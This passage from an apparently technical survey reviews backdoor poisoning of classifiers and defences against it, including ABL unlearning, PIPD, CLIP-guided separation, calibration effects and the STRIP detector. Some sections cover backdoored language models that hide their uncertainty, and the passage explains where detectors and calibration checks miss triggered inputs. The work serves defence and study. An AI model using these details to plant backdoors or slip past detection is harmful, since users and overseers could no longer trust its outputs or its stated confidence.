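Now suppose unlearning raises the average loss on A and B to 2.1. C carries the same trigger, so its loss rises too, say to 1.5. The average over C, D, E and F becomes 0.85, and the objective falls to 0.85 − 2.1 = −1.25. Unlearning has weakened the model's response to the trigger on C, a poisoned sample the defender never found.

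ABL can work with few samples because it unlearns them instead of just deleting them. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, deleting the 500 isolated images left about 4,500 poisoned ones, and a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 100%. Unlearning the same 500 images lowered the rate to 3.04%.

The floor made isolation far more precise. With γ = 0.5, all the isolated images in the BadNets test were poisoned, compared with 26% without a floor. Precision also rose from 89% to 100% on traffic signs and from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet. Floors of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same precision.

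The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results at a poisoning rate of 10%. The Trojan attack uses a watermark as its trigger, and the Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 3.04% | 85.43% → 86.11% |
| Trojan | 100% → 3.81% | 82.14% → 87.46% |
| Blend | 100% → 16.23% | 84.51% → 84.06% |
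| Dynamic | 100% → 18.46% | 83.88% → 85.34% |
| SIG | 99.46% → 0.09% | 84.16% → 88.27% |
| Feature collision | 88.52% → 0.08% | 83.32% → 82.36% |
| Latent backdoor | 99.13% → 0.06% | 81.37% → 80.52% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 97.73% → 7.69% | 83.55% → 84.76% |

The gains in clean accuracy are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts and mirroring) but used it for 60 of ABL's 100 epochs. They also describe the defended models as nearly as accurate as models trained on clean data, but on CIFAR-10 the model trained on clean data reached 89.12%, more than four points above the defended average.

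The three attacks with the slowest loss curves ended with success rates below 0.1%, while Blend and Dynamic, which the model learned quickly, were among the hardest to remove. Slow learning in the first two epochs evidently doesn't defeat a method that isolates samples only at epoch 20. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to remove because its trigger merges with the background and resembles patterns in ordinary images.

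### Slow triggers and failed isolation

Wu and colleagues plotted loss curves on CIFAR-10 with a different network, PreAct-ResNet18, for BadNets, Blend and SIG. In most cases the loss on poisoned samples again fell much faster than the loss on clean samples, and stronger triggers and higher poisoning rates widened the difference. With BadNets, however, the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly, although the attack success rate was high by the end of training.

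Their tentative explanation is that augmentation disrupts a small patch. When a random shift cuts off a patch in the corner, the model receives a mislabelled picture with no trigger. If this happens on 30% of passes, with a loss of 5 on those passes and 0 on the others, the average loss stays at 1.5 even if the model has learned the trigger perfectly.

Wu and colleagues don't report a test without augmentation. An indirect comparison is possible with the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, who recorded their curves without augmentation and found BadNets to be one of the fast attacks. That fits the explanation, but the two teams also used different networks.

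ABL can fail more completely when the poisoning rate is low. Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that adds its trigger to images from the target class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 samples that ABL isolated were poisoned, but at 5% none were, so the model unlearned 500 clean images and kept the backdoor.

They attribute this to a smaller loss gap at the lower rate. The composition of the target class may also matter. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the rate refers to the whole training set, a 10% rate puts the trigger on every training image in the target class. Any image isolated from that class is then poisoned. At a 5% rate, half of the class is clean.

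*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) and *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) propose rival defences and also report results for ABL on CIFAR-10. Their ABL results agree with the original ones for some attacks and differ greatly for others. The table gives the attack success rate after ABL.

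| Attack | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 1.11% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 1.65% | 4.4% |
| SIG | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.4% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | 1.32% | 5.2% |
| Dynamic (input-aware) | 18.46% | 5.16% | 83.0% |
| WaNet (slightly warps the image) | not tested | 2.23% | 81.2% |

The set-ups differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, and the others mostly used 5%. Chen and colleagues warn that some implementations add triggers during training instead of storing a fixed poisoned dataset. An image can then be poisoned in one epoch and clean in the next, which they expect to have a large effect on isolation. This could explain some of the disagreement, but none of the papers shows that it does.

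Xu and colleagues found that ABL also failed against BPP, which subtly reduces the number of colours in an image (99.8% attack success), and against two "clean-image" attacks, FLIP and GCB (99.6% and 100%). Clean-image attacks change labels but not the training images, so the poisoned samples have no added patch that could make them easy to fit. Slow learning of the poisoned samples could plausibly explain these failures, but the results don't include the loss curves needed to confirm it.

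The pattern changes again on CIFAR-100, where Zhu and colleagues found that ABL reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.53% but left SIG's at 97.61%. An attack's success rate against ABL on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well loss will separate its poisoned samples from clean ones on another.

### Using loss as a first guess

Chen and colleagues argue that a single loss ranking is too crude because some poisoned samples keep a high loss and some classes are easier to learn than others. Their method, Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), starts with the same modified loss as ABL. It treats the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as provisionally poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as provisionally clean, then compares the network's internal responses to the two sets.

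The comparison looks for channels, the individual feature detectors in each layer, that respond unusually strongly to the provisional poisoned set. Each channel's score is

$$d = \max_{\text{poisoned}} f - (\mu_{\text{clean}} + 3\sigma_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $f$ is the channel's response and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on the provisional clean set. If the clean responses average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the largest response in the poisoned set is 6, the score is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. PIPD adds up each training image's responses in the highest-scoring channels and splits the images into two groups by their totals. It adds the group with low totals to the clean set and repeats the comparison, for eight rounds by default.

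Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PIPD found 99.95% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues measured 90.64% and 1.07% for ABL. With 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones, those rates mean that PIPD would miss about one poisoned image and flag 29 clean ones, while ABL would miss 234 and flag 508. (ABL's default isolates only 500 images, so they must have let it isolate a larger share here.)

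Repeating the detection step was essential at a poisoning rate of 20%. The first round wrongly flagged around 30% of clean samples, and a model trained on its results still had an attack success rate of 99.81% under BadNets, compared with 0.54% after three rounds.

PIPD's initial loss ranking didn't need to be very accurate. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of the provisional poisoned set with clean images, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poisoned samples under each of five attacks. The loss ranking has to supply some genuine poisoned samples, but PIPD then sorts the data mainly by internal features.

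PIPD did less well in tests by Xu and colleagues, where the average attack success rate was 20.3% across 11 attacks, compared with 0.43% across nine in its original paper. The clean-image attacks, FLIP (66.9%) and GCB (87.7%), accounted for much of that average. Xu and colleagues' own defence also uses predictions from CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP can classify an image from a list of class names without further training, and it is not trained on the poisoned dataset.

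The method computes each training image's loss on its given label twice, once with CLIP and once with the suspect model after five epochs of training. The paper calls these losses "entropy scores" but notes that neither is Shannon entropy, so they differ from prediction entropy as defined earlier. A mislabelled image should have a high loss under CLIP. A clean-label poisoned image has a correct label, so its CLIP loss may be low, but the trigger should give it an unusually low loss in the suspect model. The method ranks all images by each score and flags those near the top of the CLIP ranking or near the bottom of the suspect model's ranking.

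The defender then retrains the model on the images that look clean, unlearns the flagged ones and steers predictions on the flagged images towards CLIP's. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 0.2% across 11 attacks, compared with 43.7% for ABL, and never exceeded 0.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 93.2%. These figures measure the whole procedure, including CLIP's guidance during retraining, so they don't show how accurate the sorting was. With a very weak version of CLIP that had an accuracy of only 7.5%, attack success was still only 0.7%.

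Zhu and colleagues take a different approach and don't sort the samples at all. They keep the side branch from their experiment as a decoy, let it learn the trigger, and remove it after training. During training, the main network's weight in the combined prediction for each image is

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{H_{\text{main}}}{H_{\text{main}} + H_{\text{side}}},$$

where $H$ is the prediction entropy of each branch. If the side branch is confident about an image (0.1 bits) and the main network is unsure (1.9 bits), the main network gets 95% of the weight. This gives it a chance to learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first, but it would also expose it to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues therefore add loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. Without these terms, attack success in the main network averaged 90.79% over five attacks.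 With them it was 0.48%.

### Clean images also have low losses

Every ranking by loss has a lowest 1%, so on a clean dataset ABL isolates clean images and trains the model to misclassify them. Li and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%. Zhu and colleagues measured larger drops, from 91.19% to 70.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.33% to 83.90% on traffic signs. Their decoy method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset.

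The gap between the two CIFAR-10 results may come from how far each team let unlearning run. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the objective keeps pushing up the loss on the isolated images long after the model has stopped predicting their labels. Chen and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop sharply as ABL's unlearning took effect, even when ABL used the same isolated samples as PIPD. PIPD raises the loss on a flagged sample only while the model still predicts that sample's label, and its clean accuracy stayed high.

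Like low loss, high confidence is an imperfect marker of poisoned samples, because a model can also be nearly certain about easy clean images. Li and colleagues tried isolating the most confident predictions after training with label smoothing, which replaces the label's target probability of 1 with a lower value. The resulting defence was much worse against the Trojan, Blend and Dynamic attacks, possibly because clean and poisoned samples had similar confidence. We would expect this similarity if training succeeds, because label smoothing gives both kinds of sample the same target probability.

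All these methods also require control over training. An attacker who has that control can alter the poisoned samples as training proceeds, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of PIPD. For downloaded models, Li and colleagues used 500 clean images and Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from a finished model without using training losses. They then made the model unlearn those triggers, which reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 0.12% with almost no loss of accuracy.

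## Calibration on clean inputs after poisoning

Researchers usually judge backdoors and defences such as ABL by clean accuracy and attack success. Neither measures how reliable a model's confidence is on clean inputs, which matters to anyone who uses that confidence to decide which predictions a person should check. Confidence on clean inputs also affects detectors, because some fail when clean predictions have low entropy and others depend on how clean predictions shift under dropout.

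A direct test of how poisoning affects calibration would compare poisoned and unpoisoned versions of the same network on clean test data, ideally over several training runs of each. Besides ECE and reliability diagrams, the comparison could use negative log-likelihood (the average cross-entropy loss on the test data) or the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). A literature search found no study that reports any of these measures for matched clean and backdoored classifiers, though one may exist. The available evidence is indirect.

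### Accuracy is a poor substitute

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how badly calibrated a model can be at a given accuracy. The worst case is a model that gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 100% and every right one the lowest confidence a top class can have, which is $1/K$ with $K$ classes. If the accuracy is $q$, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

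A ten-class classifier with 94% accuracy can have an ECE as high as 90.6%. Obadinma and colleagues studied attacks that alter inputs at test time, but this limit applies to any classifier.

Tampering during training can also damage calibration with little effect on accuracy. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. Malicious devices increased the shared model's calibration error on CIFAR-100 by 145% while changing its accuracy by less than 2%. In a healthcare case study, distorted confidence led to up to 7.2 times as many missed critical cases. The result shows that an accuracy check could miss calibration damage, but it doesn't show that ordinary backdoors cause such damage, because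 these attackers aimed to distort confidence and controlled training on their own devices.

Research on watermarks has the same gap. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed that a model's owner plant a backdoor and later use its secret responses to prove ownership. They reported no noticeable effect on the model's main task. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared many later schemes. They formally require a watermarked model to have about the same probability of a correct answer as an unmarked one, but two models can meet that requirement with very different confidence.

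### The closest measurements

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, came closest to the direct test. They compared the probabilities that a clean model and a backdoored one gave to the same clean inputs. One of their measures was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_{i} p_i (\ln p_i - \ln p_i^*),$$

averaged over inputs, where $p$ comes from the clean model and $p^*$ from the backdoored one. It is 0 if the two models agree exactly. If the clean model gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the backdoored model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.037. They also measured the correlation between the two models' correct answers, which is 1 if both models get exactly the same inputs right.

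The table shows their results for BadNets. The image models were 34-layer ResNets. The text models were versions of the pretrained language model BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB and SST-2).

| Data and training of the backdoored model | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | KL divergence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean model fine-tuned on 640 images | 94.72% → 93.58% | 0.071 | 0.697 |
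| CIFAR-10, clean model fine-tuned on full data | 94.72% → 94.79% | 0.051 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch on full data | 94.72% → 94.74% | 0.193 | 0.547 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned on 640 images | 78.79% → 75.90% | 0.273 | 0.775 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuned on 640 images | 66.27% → 53.39% | 0.684 | 0.705 |
| IMDB, fine-tuned on 64 texts | 93.59% → 78.91% | 1.009 | 0.350 |
| SST-2, fine-tuned on 64 texts | 92.32% → 87.61% | 0.367 | 0.676 |

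In the third row, the backdoored network trained from scratch had almost exactly the same accuracy as the clean one, but its probabilities were further from the clean model's than those of either fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network. The backdoor may have little to do with this, because two clean networks that start from different random weights also differ in their predictions on individual images. Zhang and colleagues don't report how large that difference is, so we can't tell how much of the 0.193 comes from the poison.

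The divergence also doesn't use the true labels, so it doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse. Suppose a clean model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence, and its backdoored copy has the same accuracy but 90% average confidence. The KL divergence would be positive even though the backdoored copy is better calibrated on average. The values also limit the change in average confidence only loosely. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.193 allows a difference of up to 31 percentage points.

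An attacker can make the difference much smaller. Zhang and colleagues penalized any change in the logits on clean data during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with 640 images, this reduced the divergence from 0.071 to 0.014, while the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the divergence fell from 0.273 to 0.046. A model backdoored this way should keep roughly the calibration of the clean model it came from, including any overconfidence.

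An earlier study had found that backdoored models are more confident about noise, so they also tested the models on trigger-free images of random noise and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%. This test easily detected the BadNets model trained from scratch but missed the fine-tuned ones. Noise has no correct class, so this result concerns confidence but not calibration.

*Confidence Matters* (2022) compares confidence on poisoned and clean training samples within the same model. As the poisoning rate rose, average confidence became much higher on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones. This gap could appear without any change in confidence on clean samples, so a comparison with a clean model is still needed to tell whether poisoning affects it.

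### How poisoning could shift clean confidence

Extra labels for the target class could make a model favour that class on clean inputs. Suppose an attacker stamps and relabels 5,000 of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images outside the target class, for a poisoning rate of 10%. The target class then has 10,000 labels and each other class has about 4,444. If the model associates the extra labels only with the trigger, the clean training images still include 5,000 from the target class but only about 4,444 from each other class. This raises the odds of the target class against any other by a factor of 5,000/4,444, or 1.125. For an image to which the model would otherwise have assigned 50% to each of the two classes, the target's probability rises to 52.9%.

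If the model instead treats the target class as more common everywhere, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the same image gets 69.2%. Either way, the effect is small where the model is already certain, since a factor of 2.25 changes a logit margin by 0.81, which matters little if the margin was 10. The watermark proposed by Adi and colleagues should largely avoid this bias because its trigger images, as Ngo and colleagues describe them, are abstract pictures with random labels.

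A faint trigger can also act as label noise. In the same example, one in nine images outside the target class has the wrong label. If the model couldn't detect the trigger, its best-fitting confidence in the true class of those images would be 88.9%. It could still classify them all correctly, which would make it underconfident by 11 points. A completely invisible trigger would be useless to the attacker, but training may hide a visible one part of the time. Wu and colleagues suspected that random shifts cut off small patches in the corner. If that happened on 30% of passes, about 3.6% of the apparently clean images outside the target class would have the wrong label, and the best-fitting confidence would be 96.4%. A large network may do worse, because it can memorize individual wrong labels.

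Fine-tuning raises confidence on clean inputs if it gives the model more time to fit clean examples it already classifies correctly, which Guo and colleagues linked to overconfidence. To separate this effect from that of the poison, researchers would need to fine-tune a second copy of the model on only the same clean images for the same number of steps.

The loss on clean data may barely register such a change. For a linear model at a minimum of its clean loss, Zhang and colleagues derive an approximation for how much the loss rises when the logits change slightly. With only two classes, it simplifies to

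$$\text{rise in loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p\,(1-p)\, d^2,$$

averaged over inputs, where $p$ is the model's confidence and $d$ is the change in the logit margin.

If the margin increases by 0.5 on inputs with 90% confidence, confidence rises to 93.7%, but the formula gives a loss increase of only 0.011. This suggests that a backdoor can shift confidence by several percentage points while barely raising the training loss. The approximation assumes that the model's loss is at a minimum on the data, which is usually not true of test data.

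### How little the best clean prediction has to change

These shifts are possible, but a backdoor doesn't require them. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor under certain conditions. It also bounds the damage to clean predictions, building on *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), which defines clean *risk* as the average discrepancy between a model's output and the true class probability. Clean risk is more informative than accuracy. In a two-class problem where the discrepancy is the absolute difference, a model's calibration error can't exceed its risk.

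The proof treats the training data as random draws from a mixture, with a share $1 - 1/n$ of clean data and a share $1/n$ at the poisoned point, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The best possible predictor for this mixture gives the same probabilities as the best clean predictor everywhere except at that point. A model's risk on the mixture is therefore

$$r_{\text{mixture}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r_{\text{clean}} + \frac{1}{n}\, r_{\text{poison}}.$$

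The last term can't be negative, so dropping it gives

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{1}{1 - 1/n}\, r_{\text{mixture}}.$$

With 50,000 training examples, the factor is 1.00002, so a model with a risk of 0.05 on the mixture has a clean risk of at most 0.050001. The same reasoning gives a factor of 1.11 at a poisoning rate of 10%, provided that no clean image looks like a poisoned one.

Poisoning doesn't change some linear models' predictions on clean inputs. If all clean inputs are zero along the trigger's direction, as with a pixel that is always black, the weight on the trigger never affects their predictions. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an unused dimension to their datasets. Across 100 random test samples, the clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

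The bound has an important gap because it only relates the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs to that model's risk on the mixture. If poisoning makes training less successful, both risks can be higher than those of a model trained on clean data. Real networks are often far from the best possible predictor, as the calibration errors of networks trained on clean data show.

Peinemann and colleagues also planted one-poison backdoors in neural networks, and the attacks succeeded on all test inputs. They found no significant increase in prediction error overall, although clean accuracy fell modestly in some cases. They trained these networks on squared error and measured accuracy, so the tests don't show what would happen to softmax confidence. Some of the attacks also used large triggers. On CIFAR-10, the vector added at test time was about four times as long as the largest clean image vector.

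### What a pooled figure hides

Even a well-measured ECE can fail to reveal a backdoor if most of the test inputs are clean. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test inputs carry a trigger. The model classifies 94% of the clean inputs correctly, with average confidence of 97%. It assigns every triggered input to the target class with confidence near 100%, but none of them belongs to that class.

| Inputs | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
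|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,900 | 9,306 | 94.00% | 97.00% | 3.0 |
| Triggered | 100 | 0 | 0% | about 100% | about 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,306 | 93.06% | 97.03% | 4.0 |

The model's calibration on triggered inputs is as bad as it could be, but the overall calibration gap rises by only one point. If 0.1% of inputs carried the trigger, the gap would rise from 3.0 to 3.1 points. Two clean models could easily differ by more than that.

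The gap can even shrink if the model is underconfident on clean inputs, as Hekler and colleagues found for some newer designs. If the clean confidence in the example were 93%, one point below clean accuracy, overall confidence would be 93.07% and overall accuracy 93.06%, so the model would look almost perfectly calibrated on average. Lee and colleagues add up the difference between accuracy and confidence over bins and call the result *signed ECE*. It shows the direction of an error but allows opposite errors to cancel. Ordinary ECE prevents cancellation between bins, but errors on clean and triggered inputs in the same bin can still offset each other.

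*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a test-time attack that needs no backdoor and instead injects misleading content into the pages a model reads. All four model configurations had an ECE below 4% on clean pages. On pages with injected content, the ECE ranged from 6.90% to 52.82% and exceeded 38% in six of the eight combinations of model and attack. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting an answer rejected more predictions but didn't reliably remove the errors. If a backdoor's outputs are near-certain, a threshold could even increase the proportion of accepted predictions that come from triggered inputs. In the example above, rejecting 20% of the clean inputs and none of the triggered ones would raise that proportion from 1% to about 1.25%.

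### Why temperature scaling does not repair triggered inputs

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it uses the same temperature for clean and triggered inputs. Suppose that a model has 97% confidence but 94% accuracy on clean inputs, and that the nine classes it doesn't predict have equal logits on every input. The predicted class then leads the others by a logit margin of 5.67 on clean inputs, and dividing the logits by $T = 1.15$ lowers the confidence to the correct 94%. If triggered inputs have a margin of 15, their confidence after the same correction is still 99.998%.

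Lowering confidence on triggered inputs to 50% would take a temperature of about 6.8, which would also lower confidence on clean inputs to 20%. The predicted classes would not change, so clean accuracy would stay at 94% and the attack would succeed as often as before.

Calibration always refers to a particular population of inputs and labels. *BaDExpert* (2023) uses this by comparing two models' confidence in the suspect class. One model should be well calibrated for clean data and the other for backdoor data with the attacker's labels. The ratio of their confidences indicates which population an input came from, and the second model supplies information that rescaling a single model's confidence cannot recover. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, this method detected over 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

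The data used for recalibration may also contain poisoned images. If 10% of the held-out images in the example carried the trigger and the attacker's label, the model would appear to classify those images correctly with high confidence. The apparent gap would narrow from 3.0 points to 2.7, and the fitted temperature would probably be too low.

A related problem affects *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of possible classes and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee can fail if an attacker has tampered with the training or calibration data. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) limit the influence of any one example by combining classifiers trained on separate parts of the data and prediction sets calibrated on separate subsets. Lee and colleagues found that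 their attack on confidence still worked after standard recalibration.

### Poisoning aimed at uncertainty

Some attackers change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted such backdoors in four language models that answered multiple-choice questions. The trigger made the models spread their probability more evenly over the options and was designed to leave the top answer unchanged. Most image backdoors instead make the model nearly certain of its answer.

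If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over six options, its confidence is about 17%. If it still answers 70% of the questions correctly, it is underconfident by about 53 percentage points. A user who relies on confidence might discard many correct answers.

With a short text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for QWen2-7B, LLaMa3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a question if uncertainty was higher with the trigger than without it. They measured uncertainty by prediction entropy and by the size of the conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates. Under this criterion, a tiny increase in entropy counts as much as a large one.

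The backdoor didn't always transfer to new settings. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral but stayed at 100% for the other three models. On biomedical questions, it fell to 57.2% for Mistral and remained high for the others. A trigger that moved entropy up or down at random would score about 50%, so 57.2% is weak evidence of a working attack. Zeng and colleagues also infer from similar accuracy that the backdoor didn't affect clean questions, but the models' calibration on those questions could still have changed.

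An attacker can also create false certainty about a single input. Many systems rely on low model confidence to reject inputs unlike their training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) studied how to defeat this check in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*. They used correctly labeled poisoned samples to create a region of high confidence around one such input, so that the model would accept it. They report that the attack worked on several image datasets and on a system for detecting COVID-19 misinformation, without reducing overall performance.

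A standard calibration test would probably miss this attack. The chosen input comes from outside the model's normal data, so it wouldn't usually appear in the test set. Even if it did, one confident error among 10,000 predictions would change the ECE by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

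## Blending images to expose triggered inputs: STRIP

A company that deploys a downloaded classifier can test each input as it arrives, but high confidence alone doesn't distinguish triggered inputs from easy clean ones. STRIP (strong intentional perturbation), which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore checks whether the model's confidence stays high when another image is blended into the input. The defender needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images.

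### How the test works

STRIP has four steps:

1. Copy the incoming image $N$ times.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from the held-out set, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the model on the $N$ blends and calculate the prediction entropy of each output.
4. Average the entropies and flag the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

If $H_n$ is the prediction entropy of the $n$th blend, the score is

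$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

Suppose $N$ is 4 and the threshold is 0.28 bits. If the blends of a clean photograph have entropies of 1.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.9 and STRIP accepts the photograph. If the blends of a triggered photograph have entropies of 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 and 0, the average is 0.001 and STRIP flags it.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with their backdoored digit classifier, whose target class is 7. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied. When they stamped the trigger on the same 8 before blending, the model predicted 7 every time.

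"STRIP: A Defence Against Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" describes the score as a measure of how random the predicted classes are, but the formula measures how uncertain the prediction for each blend is. Suppose half the blends of a clean image are classified as "cat" with probability 0.999 and the other half as "dog" with probability 0.999. The predicted class varies between blends, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so STRIP would flag the image. Taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities would give about 1 bit. The test therefore requires a model whose predictions become less confident on blended images, and an overconfident model may not meet this requirement.

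### Why a dominant trigger survives

In a linear classifier, the logits for an even blend of two pictures are the averages of the logits for each picture. If the "cat" logit is 5 higher than the "dog" logit on a clean cat picture, and 5 lower on a dog picture, the two classes tie in the blend. The entropy is then 1 bit if the other classes are far behind.

Now suppose the cat picture contains a trigger with "horse" as the target class, and "horse" leads every other class by 15. On the dog picture, "dog" still leads "horse" by 5. In the blend, "horse" leads "dog" by (15 − 5)/2 = 5, so the model still predicts "horse", with a confidence of 99.3% and an entropy of about 0.06 bits.

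If "horse" had led by only 5 on the triggered picture, the blend would have been another tie. STRIP works only if the target class leads by more on triggered inputs than the true class does on clean ones, but the derivation by Wang and colleagues guarantees only the same minimum margin for both.

Deep networks aren't linear, so the arithmetic is only approximate. Blending also makes the trigger fainter than it was in training, and Flynn and colleagues showed that a model trained on a bold trigger can respond weakly to a faint one.

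### A threshold from clean images

The defender has no triggered inputs, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues calculate the STRIP score for a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and choose the false rejection rate they are willing to accept. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is

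$$0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27.$$

The published boundary is 0.28, and rounding in the mean and standard deviation can explain the difference. Accepting a false rejection rate of 2% raises the boundary to 0.36, and accepting only 0.5% lowers it to 0.20.

Even with a false rejection rate of 1%, most of STRIP's alarms can be false. If 100 of 100,000 inputs carry a trigger and STRIP catches all of them, it also flags about 999 clean inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

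The normal curve is only an approximation, since entropy can't be negative and a normal variable can. On MNIST, the clean scores averaged 0.196 bits with a standard deviation of 0.074, so the fitted curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero. Gao and colleagues got a negative boundary on MNIST when they tried a false rejection rate of 0.05%. No input can score below such a boundary, so the detector would never flag anything.

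### Results and cost in the original tests

For each dataset and trigger, Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 blends per input. The table gives their results at a false rejection rate of 1%. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean score, mean (standard deviation) | Boundary | False acceptance rate |
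|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 (0.074) | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape over the whole image | 0.189 (0.071) | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 (0.30) | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 (0.31) | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 (0.19) | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues report an overall false acceptance rate below 1% in the abstract, and claim in the text that a false rejection rate of 1% always achieves this. The first row contradicts the second claim, because STRIP missed 37 of the 2,000 digits stamped with the square, or 1.85%. The false acceptance rate for that trigger fell below 1%, to 0.75%, only when the defender accepted a false rejection rate of 3%. The paper compares STRIP with other detectors using an overall rate of 0.46%, which is the average of 1.85% and three zeros.

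Some of the triggered inputs that STRIP misses are harmless because the trigger fails to produce the target class. This was true of most of the triggered CIFAR-10 images that STRIP accepted in one test. It can't explain most of the misses on MNIST, however, because the square trigger failed to produce a 7 on only 0.14% of stamped digits.

The MNIST models had the lowest clean scores, which left the least room for a boundary between clean and triggered images. For the heart trigger, reducing the false rejection rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered the boundary from 0.0235 to 0.0057 and raised the false acceptance rate from 0% to 1.5%. The gap was far wider for the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, whose lowest clean score was 0.029 and highest triggered score was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹.

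STRIP also caught faint and large triggers on CIFAR-10. With a 90% transparent patch, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. With a cartoon covering the whole picture at 70% transparency, it separated all the clean and triggered images. However, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024, so a defender would have had to set the threshold in a gap about a thousandth of a bit wide.

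STRIP's running time depends on $N$. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much, which happened at about 10 on GTSRB. With a 20-layer ResNet and $N = 10$, making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, so the check took 1.32 times as long. Running the prediction and the check one after the other would take about 10.8 milliseconds per input, but a system with spare capacity could run them in parallel.

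### An ordinary attack that passed

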